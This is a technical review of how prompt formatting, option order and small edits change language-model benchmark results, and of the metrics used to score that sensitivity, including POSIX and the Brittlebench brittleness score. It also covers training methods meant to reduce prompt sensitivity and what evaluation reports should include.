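Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, ran the original setup of an earlier system, PoLar, and found that its entire accuracy gain came from repairing the format of the answers. PoLar used a small program called a router to decide, for each question, which layers of a language model to skip or repeat. The gain had appeared to come from adapting the computation to the question, but one fixed arrangement of layers, used for every question, did better than the router. When the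 prompt already secured the answer format, the router's first choice for all six models was to run the layers in their normal order.

Repairing the format doesn't always recover correct answers. In *Less is MoE* (2026), a language model copied the text of an option instead of giving its letter in 23.6 percent of its outputs on a Chinese exam benchmark. After researchers removed parts of the model, this fell to 5.9 percent, but accuracy rose by only 1.3 to 4.2 points. The gain should have been around 14 points if the scoring software had marked every copied answer wrong and the model's choices in those outputs had been as accurate as in the rest. The paper attributes the smaller gain to the copied option often being wrong anyway.

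*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) tested language models that had been deliberately damaged. When a template required the answer twice, 83 percent of the errors at intermediate damage broke the template, and 79 percent of those outputs still contained the correct answer. An output that breaks the template can therefore contain either a right or a wrong answer, and a tester shouldn't assume either.

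### Three failures and how to tell them apart

A lower score after a format change can mean that the model chose a different answer or that the scoring program couldn't read its answer. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives a medical example. The correct diagnosis is option B, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and the prompt asks for JSON with a field called "answer". After one rewording, the model still chose COPD but called the field "My answer is", so a program looking for "answer" would find nothing. After another, it chose pulmonary oedema. The edits went beyond format, but the outputs illustrate both failures.

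When a change in prompt format changes a model's choice, the model may be favoring a different option letter rather than assessing the question differently. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Phi-3 Mini chose the correct answer, "coronary sinus" (option B), under three prompt styles and chose "inferior vena cava" (option A) under two others. All five replies were readable, but it isn't clear whether those two styles changed which vein the model favored or made it more likely to answer A regardless of content.

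| Failure | What has changed | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | The form of the answer | Have a person or LLM judge read the raw output |
| Changed choice among options | The option selected, because of its label or position | Reorder and relabel the options |
| Changed answer in substance | What the model takes to be true | Ask for the answer in words, without options |

A tester can work through them in this order:

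1. Run the unchanged prompt twice, to see how many answers change by chance.
2. Save every raw output, and have a person or a judge read those that the software couldn't. Do the same for a sample of those it could, in case it extracted the wrong text. Report accuracy before and after this correction.
3. For the readable answers that changed, convert each letter back into the text of the option. Then repeat the question under both formats with the options in several orders and with different labels.
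4. If the model keeps choosing the same letter or position, the labels or the order are driving its choice. If it keeps choosing one text under the old format and another under the new, the change is probably one of substance.
5. To confirm this, remove the options, ask for a short answer under both formats, and have readers compare the meanings. This doesn't work for questions such as "Which of the following is a mammal?", which need their options.

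#### Testing the effect of option order

Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. Suppose one model always picks "carbon dioxide" and another always picks option A. Over the four rotations, the first model gives four different letters and the second gives four different texts. A tester who compares texts will correctly find the first model consistent and the second inconsistent, while a tester who compares letters will find the opposite.

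The position of the correct answer can also mislead people trying to improve a model. Westerhoff and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, the layer arrangements and the router had adapted to that position rather than to the answer's content.

### Factual and opinion questions

Researchers sometimes give language models political or social surveys and treat the replies as the model's values. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether such replies are as stable as answers to factual questions. They used three factual benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, and three sets of opinion items, including the World Values Survey. Models from four families answered each item under many prompt variants, with randomness turned off.

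Opinion items have no correct answer, so Kamal and colleagues measured consistency, which is the share of variants that gave the most common answer. If a model replies "agree" to eight of ten variants, its consistency on that item is 0.8. The averages were:

| Change | Factual | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
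| Spelling errors | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| All | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Kamal and colleagues conclude that option order is the strongest source of instability. This may result from a scoring mistake of the kind just described. They say they converted substitute labels, such as numbers, back to the original options, but don't clearly say they did the same after shuffling the options. If they compared letters rather than the options themselves, a model that chose the same option each time would look inconsistent, and the low figures in the first row would be partly or wholly an artefact.

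Without that row, average consistency is still higher for factual questions (0.91) than for opinion questions (0.86). Format, with a difference of 13 points, accounts for almost half of the remaining gap. Changes of wording affected both kinds of question almost equally, except for paraphrase, where the gap was 5 points.

There are at least two possible explanations for why survey answers change more easily than factual ones. A model that has learned a fact will strongly favour one option, while several replies to a survey item may be nearly equally likely, so a small change to the prompt can change the answer. Survey options are also often adjacent points on a scale. A move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a full change of answer, although it would hardly alter a description of the model's politics. Under either explanation, a single reply to a survey item is poor evidence of a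 stable opinion.

### Training for prompt invariance

Developers could also try to make models less sensitive to prompt format by varying the prompts during training. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on a public set of instructions, once with ordinary line breaks and once with random delimiters. They report no consistent improvement from the random delimiters. But the model was already fairly insensitive after training with line breaks, when its MMLU score ranged only from 57.0 to 58.1 percent across all 30 delimiters. After training with random delimiters, the range was slightly wider, from 54.3 to 56.5 percent. Su and colleagues don't give the range for this model before fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning may have removed the sensitivity, or the model may never have had it.

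Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), studied training on several phrasings of each instruction and found that the phrasings partly interfere with each other. Each training example produces a gradient, which specifies how far and in which direction to adjust each of the model's parameters. For 57 percent of the parameters, the gradients from at least two phrasings of the same instruction had opposite directions. Averaging the gradients, as standard training does, cancelled about a fifth of their size.

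Sadrieh's methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, adapt techniques for merging separately trained models. Prompt-TIES drops very small adjustments, finds the direction shared by most phrasings, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three phrasings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is about 1.3, while Prompt-TIES ignores the −1 and uses 2.5. Prompt-DARE drops adjustments at random instead of by size, and scales up the rest to compensate.

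The thesis compares these methods with three existing approaches on four models from two families. One of the three, training on more phrasings, raised accuracy the most. The other two penalised differences between the model's outputs, or between its internal representations, when the wording changed. None of the three reliably reduced the variation in results on individual examples. Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE nearly halved the variance with little loss of accuracy, but only when training updated all of the model's parameters. Halving a variance reduces the standard deviation by about 29 percent, so the models remain quite sensitive to wording.

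Sadrieh also found that few phrasings were best or worst for every example. On average, 54 percent of the variation on individual examples came from the interaction between phrasing and example, so choosing one good template can't solve the problem. The finding agrees with the human annotations in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where individual verdicts changed more than the averages suggested. The thesis treats its templates mainly as different phrasings, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends to new delimiters or option labels.

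*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to larger changes, training models on multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of the same question. The true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank versions can change the correct answer as well as the layout, so each version needs its own answer key.

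## Turning perturbation results into robustness scores

A perturbation test produces a grid of results, with a row for each question and a column for each version of the prompt. A robustness score reduces the grid to one number, and different scores discard different information. In this invented grid, 1 is a right answer and 0 is a wrong one.

| Question | Clean | Typos | Extra spaces | Quotation marks |
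|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Scores based on accuracy

Write a₀ for accuracy on the clean prompts and a₁ to aₘ for accuracy on m perturbed versions. Three common scores are

mean drop = a₀ − (a₁ + … + aₘ) / m

relative drop = mean drop / a₀

worst drop = a₀ − the lowest of a₁ to aₘ

In the grid, accuracy is 75 percent on the clean prompts and 50, 75 and 25 percent on the others. The mean drop is 25 points, the relative drop is 33 percent and the worst drop is 50 points.

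The mean drop does not show that quotation marks did a lot of harm and extra spaces did none. It also depends on which edits the tester included, since adding ten harmless ones would make any model look more robust.

The relative drop accounts for a model's clean accuracy. In Brittlebench's word-level tests, GPT-5 lost 9.3 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.4, but those losses were 13 percent of GPT-5's clean score and 22 percent of Llama's. The relative drop doesn't account for guessing, though. On questions with four options, a fall from 30 to 27 percent is a relative drop of only 10 percent, but the model has lost three of its five points above the 25 percent expected from chance.

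The worst drop uses the single most harmful version for the whole test. The worst-case accuracy defined in the first section is stricter because it uses the worst version of each question. If typos cause new errors on a tenth of the questions and extra spaces cause new errors on a different tenth, the worst drop is 10 points, but worst-case accuracy is 20 points below clean accuracy.

### Changed answers behind a steady average

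All three scores miss changes that cancel out. Suppose an edit turns b right answers wrong and r wrong answers right, out of n questions. Then

accuracy drop = (b − r) / n

share of answers that change between right and wrong = (b + r) / n

In the confusable-word test from the first section, b = 30 and r = 20 would fit Tran's figures, a drop of 0.85 points with about fifty changed answers out of 1,172. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is then

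(b − r ± 1.96 × √(b + r − (b − r)² / n)) / n

which runs from −0.3 to 2.0 points. A tester who looked only at accuracy couldn't rule out that the edit did nothing.

Random sampling is unlikely to explain the fifty changes, because Tran's software took the model's highest-ranked option as its answer instead of having the model write one. Doubling some of the spaces lowered accuracy even less, by 0.34 points, but it still led a model to choose stained glass windows over a brick wall as the opaque object. Tran doesn't name the models, and the results are a preview of an unpublished study.

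The flip rate reflects these changes but doesn't distinguish repairs from damage, so it is better to report b and r separately. Like the failure rate of an invariance test, the flip rate is informative only alongside clean accuracy.

### POSIX

Accuracy can't distinguish a model that repeats the same wrong answer from one that gives a new wrong answer to every rewording. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose an index that can. Take N prompts with the same intent, x₁ to x_N, and let y_j be the model's response to x_j, with a length of L_j tokens. The index measures how much the probability of each response changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it:

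ψ = (1 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ (1 / L_j) × |ln(P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j))|

The sum covers all pairs of prompts i and j, and POSIX is the average of ψ over all prompt sets in the test. Suppose a model answers "B" to two prompts, with a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.4 under the other. The answer stays the same, but each of the two terms is ln 2, so ψ is 0.69.

POSIX doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that is always wrong in the same way, with the same confidence, gets the best possible score of zero. Dividing by length can also hide a serious change. If a prompt halves the probability of one decisive word in a 100-token reply and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the term for that reply is only 0.007. The tester also needs the probability of a given response under any prompt, which many commercial services don't provide.

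Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. On MMLU, scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.67 for changes to the prompt template and from 0.07 to 0.53 for spelling errors. Some of the template effect may come from the layout of the reply, because "B" can be very unlikely under a template that leads the model to reply "The answer is B", even though the model's choice is the same. They acknowledge that equivalent replies in different words can have very different probabilities. On open-ended instructions, where replies have no option letter, paraphrasing had the largest effect in six of the eight models.

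### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, designed two scores for classifiers that return only a label. The tester rewords the instructions many times (30 in their experiments) and runs every text under every rewording. For one text, let p(c) be the share of rewordings that produce label c, out of C possible labels. Then

sensitivity = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) / ln C

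This is 0 if the label never changes and 1 if all labels are equally common. The second score compares two texts that have the same correct label, with shares p and p′:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − p′(c)|

Suppose the task is to say whether a question asks for a person, a place or a number. Under 30 rewordings, one question about a person gets "person" 24 times and "place" 6 times, so its sensitivity is 0.46. Another gets "person" 15 times and "number" 15 times, so its sensitivity is 0.63. The consistency between the two questions is 0.5.

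Errica and colleagues suggest reading the scores together. If a classifier is sensitive but consistent, the rewordings cause similar mistakes throughout a class, so improving the prompt may help. If it is sensitive and inconsistent, the classifier itself may be the problem. However, the shares p(c) don't show which rewording produced which label, so the tester has to go back to the grid to find a bad prompt. Two questions can each get "place" under six rewordings and be perfectly consistent by this formula, even if the six rewordings are different for each question.

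Low sensitivity doesn't imply accuracy either. With the simplest prompts, Llama 3 70B had a sensitivity of 0.127 and an F1 score of 0.848 when sorting questions by what they ask for. On a seven-class set from the Web of Science, its sensitivity was lower, at 0.043, but so was its F1 score, at 0.627.

Consistency has a different meaning here than in the study by Kamal and colleagues discussed in the last section, where it is closer to the opposite of sensitivity.

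### A score based on interactions between words

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a model by measuring how it combines the words of a question and whether a new template changes those combinations. The score is meant to detect instability even when the answer stays the same.

1. Hide every possible subset of the words in the question and its options, while leaving the template visible. For each subset, record v, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer.
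2. Calculate an interaction for each set of words, which is the part of v that appears only when all of them are visible. For two words, it is v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).
3. Rescale the interactions by size, and keep those above 0.1 under either template.
4. For each one that remains, compare its values I and I′ under the two templates, using |I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2). Average the results over interactions, pairs of templates and questions.

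The idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, illustrates step 2. Suppose v is 0 with both words hidden, 0.1 with only "green" visible, 0.2 with only "hand" visible, and 1.5 with both visible. The interaction is then 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.2.

The ratio in step 4 is always between 0 and 2. In a published example, one interaction moved from 0.6242 to 0.6076, which gives 0.03, and another moved from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which gives 2. Every change of sign gives exactly 2, however small the values, so a move from 0.11 to −0.001 gives the same result as the second example.

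Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models with five templates that differed in details such as letter case and separators. Scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.75, so even the steadiest model looks unstable on this scale. In individual cases where the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the strong interactions still changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. It isn't clear how much this matters to a user who gets the same answer. Models with higher scores tended to change their answers more often, which supports the measure but doesn't show that it can predict which answers will flip.

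The method also requires a lot of computation. A question with 12 words, counting its options, needs 4,096 masked versions per template, and one with 20 words needs over a million. Qin and colleagues reduce the number of versions by keeping uninformative words fixed and treating some phrases as single words.

By this measure, larger models and models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive to prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues found that neither size nor instruction training reliably helped. The two studies used different models and different scores, and either difference could explain the disagreement. In both studies, adding even one worked example to the prompt usually reduced sensitivity.

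### Brittlebench

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, applies 15 kinds of edit to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are HumanEval, for programming, and GSM8K, for school maths. The edits fall into four categories: word-level changes, padding, added context (such as a persona or an emotional phrase) and paraphrases.

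The commercial models are the August 2025 version of GPT-5, with reasoning set to minimal, and Claude Opus 4.5. Both companies have since released newer models, so the results describe the frontier models of 2025. The table shows clean accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and how many points accuracy dropped under the most harmful edit in each category. The prompts had no worked examples.

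| Model | Clean | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | rose |
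| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | rose |

Romanou and colleagues describe these figures as the drop from the worst edit for each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. But the word-level figures match the result of averaging each edit's drop over the benchmarks first and then taking the largest average. The method they describe would give drops at least as large.

The two commercial models' word-level figures come from different edits. Claude's worst drop came from random runs of extra spaces, and GPT-5's came from typos. Claude lost less than GPT-5 on typos (4.28 points against 9.32) but more on extra spaces (6.49 against 4.50). Averaged over all six word-level edits, Claude lost 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5, roughly half to three fifths of their worst drops. The 95 percent intervals for the worst drops overlap, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

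All 12 edits outside the padding category lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, even putting spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's score by 0.2. Padding, which leaves the question itself intact, barely lowered GPT-5's score. GPT-5 may have memorised some of the questions word for word, so that any change to them lowers its score. Or the clean and padded runs may have differed from the others in some unreported way. Rerunning the clean prompts alongside the edited ones would help distinguish these explanations.

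The headline drop of up to about 21 percent appears to be the 21.61 percentage points that Llama 3.1 8B lost when quotation marks surrounded the prompt, which is a relative drop of 50 percent. With worked examples in the prompt, the same padding left this model at 10.7 percent accuracy, far below guessing. The software accepted only answers inside a required tag, so many of the replies were probably unreadable rather than wrong. Worked examples increased the worst loss from padding in four of the six open models, although other studies report that they help.

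#### Programming and maths

On HumanEval, word-level edits cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2 to 0.9 percent. The models copied the broken words into their code, for example writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs failed to run. This is a real failure, but it is weak evidence of whether the models understood the problems.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 65.1 percent on clean questions and Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8. Averaged over the perturbations, Qwen's score fell to 41.5 and Llama's rose slightly to 55.1, which put Llama ahead.

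#### Rankings

When people use a leaderboard to choose a model, the ranking matters more than the size of a drop in score. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. Tran summarises this as a reversal between two models, but the 63 percent includes any change in the order of the six, even a swap between two with nearly equal scores.

Rank correlations better show the size of these changes. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. With no worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the clean ranking was 0.82 for typos, about what three separate swaps would produce. It was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for blank lines around the prompt. Romanou and colleagues don't report how often the ranking changes when the same clean prompts are run twice, so some of the 63 percent may be chance.

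#### Pairs of edits and chain-of-thought

Paired edits, tested only with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, produced losses of up to about 45 percent. A second edit rarely undid the damage from the first. A score built from single edits may therefore overstate robustness to messages that contain several kinds of error, but these tests can't show how well this holds for other models or benchmarks.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, slightly reduced the accuracy lost to perturbation. Romanou and colleagues tested it on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted common words and extra spaces. Accuracy fell from 92.00 to 89.21 percent without chain-of-thought, and from 93.02 to 90.64 percent with it. The drop shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points, a reduction of 15 percent, not the 17 percent they report.

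In the main results, the same three edits lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points, nearly twice as much as in the chain-of-thought analysis. One likely reason is that the chain-of-thought analysis left out questions where the software couldn't extract an answer. It also appears to pool all questions, so large benchmarks count for more, whereas the main results weight the benchmarks equally.

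GPT-5 also scored the quality of Claude's reasoning out of 100, and the scores fell by 2 to 3 points when the prompts contained errors. Reasoning with higher scores led to the right answer more often, and Romanou and colleagues infer that reasoning protects a model only if the errors don't disrupt the reasoning. But GPT-5 was given the correct answer along with each piece of reasoning, so it may have scored reasoning higher for pointing to that answer.

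### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

Brittlebench also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from the prompts. Let pᵢ be the share of prompt versions under which the model gets question i right, and let P be the average of pᵢ over all questions. A quantity that is always 0 or 1 and has an average of p has a variance of p(1 − p). So

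total variance = P(1 − P) = P − P²

variance within questions = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = P − average of pᵢ²

variance between questions = average of pᵢ² − P²

The last two add up to the first, because the average of pᵢ² cancels. The brittleness score is the variance within questions divided by the total variance.

In the grid at the start of this section, the four questions have pᵢ values of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so P is 0.5625 and the total variance is 0.246. The variances within the questions are 0, 0.1875, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.109. The brittleness score is 0.109 / 0.246, or 44 percent.

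For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the within-question variances and divide by the sum of the total variances. They report that prompts account for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than about 25 percent in the commercial ones. Larger open models were not clearly better than smaller ones.

A share of half can reflect a small effect. Suppose a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right under half of the prompts. The total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the variance within questions is 2 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.005. Because the total variance is so small, the brittleness score is about 51 percent, even though the model averages only 1 point below a perfect score.

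A large effect can also produce a low brittleness score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in all 16 versions, and the other 20 correctly only in the clean version. Each of the 15 edits lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the brittleness score is only 8 percent, because the model gets those 20 questions wrong so consistently that the formula treats them as hard.

Guessing also raises the score. If a model picks one of four options at random for each prompt, pᵢ is about 0.25 for every question and nearly all the variance is within questions. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high scores on MMLU and GPQA, where prompts account for over half the variance, to models nearly mastering the material. Guessing seems at least as likely an explanation for GPQA, since most of the small models in LANTERN scored close to chance on it.

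They acknowledge two other limits. A harsher set of edits would raise every model's score, so the scores allow comparisons only between models tested on the same set. The method also records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

### Worst cases and single runs

Like the spread across prompt formats, the worst drop tends to grow as the tester tries more variants, even if none of them has any effect. Suppose every variant has the same true accuracy as the clean prompt, which the tester knows exactly, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The expected worst drop is then:

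| Variants tried | Expected worst drop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

This affects comparisons within Brittlebench, which has six word-level edits but three in each of the other categories. The difference is far too small to explain a drop of 9 points, but it matters for drops of 1 or 2 points. One remedy is to pick the most harmful variant using half of the questions and measure its effect on the other half.

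Single runs create a similar problem for the variance split. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting a question right, whatever the prompt. With one run per prompt, its answers will vary by chance, but the formula counts all of that variation as an effect of the prompts. The full derivation in Brittlebench has a third term for variation between runs, which Romanou and colleagues assume is close to zero. They ran Claude at a randomness setting of zero, but even at that setting hosted models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

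Repeating each prompt R times separates the two sources. Let s² be the average variance between repeated runs of the same prompt, and w the variance between the averages for different prompts. Then

variance due to prompts ≈ w − s² / R

In the even-chance example, s² is 0.25. With ten runs per prompt, w would be about 0.025 from chance alone, so the estimated prompt effect is close to zero, as it should be. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, but repeating runs on only a random sample of questions is usually enough to estimate the noise.

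### What to report

Many benchmark comparisons do not report how much their results could vary by chance. A review of 445 articles on benchmarks by Bean and colleagues found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*).

The first improvement is to use many prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues argued for this in *State of What Art?* (2024), and Tran cites them for the finding that single-prompt results are too unreliable to report alone. A report should give the average over prompts, the standard deviation, the lowest score and the number of prompts. Testers should use the same prompts for every model they compare. The main obstacle is cost, and Chatterjee and colleagues point to PromptEval, a 2024 method for evaluating many templates on a limited budget.

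Confidence intervals should account for the clean and perturbed prompts containing the same questions. If accuracy in Tran's confusable-word test were around 80 percent, treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give a margin of error of about 3.2 points on the drop, while pairing the answers by question would give about 1.2 points. To compare two models, the tester can subtract one model's loss from the other's on each question and calculate an interval for the average difference.

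All versions of a question should stay together in this calculation. A thousand questions with 15 edits each produce 15,000 answers, but a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the others, so these answers contain much less information than answers to 15,000 separate questions would. If the conclusion is meant to apply to new benchmarks as well as new questions, the interval should also reflect differences between benchmarks. Brittlebench does this by resampling its six multiple-choice benchmarks.

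A robustness report should give separate results for each perturbation family and severity level. Qwen3-8B lost up to 16.5 points from padding and 0.6 from paraphrases. Brittlebench's average over the four categories is 6.6 points, which is not close to either figure. A developer whose users type on phones needs the figures for typos, but can ignore the padding result if the software always formats prompts the same way.

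Testers should publish the prompt templates, the rule for extracting answers and the grid of results, along with the details needed to repeat the edits. Readers can use the grid to calculate the accuracy drops, the flips and the brittleness score, or to choose a different worst case, but they can't reconstruct the grid from a single score.
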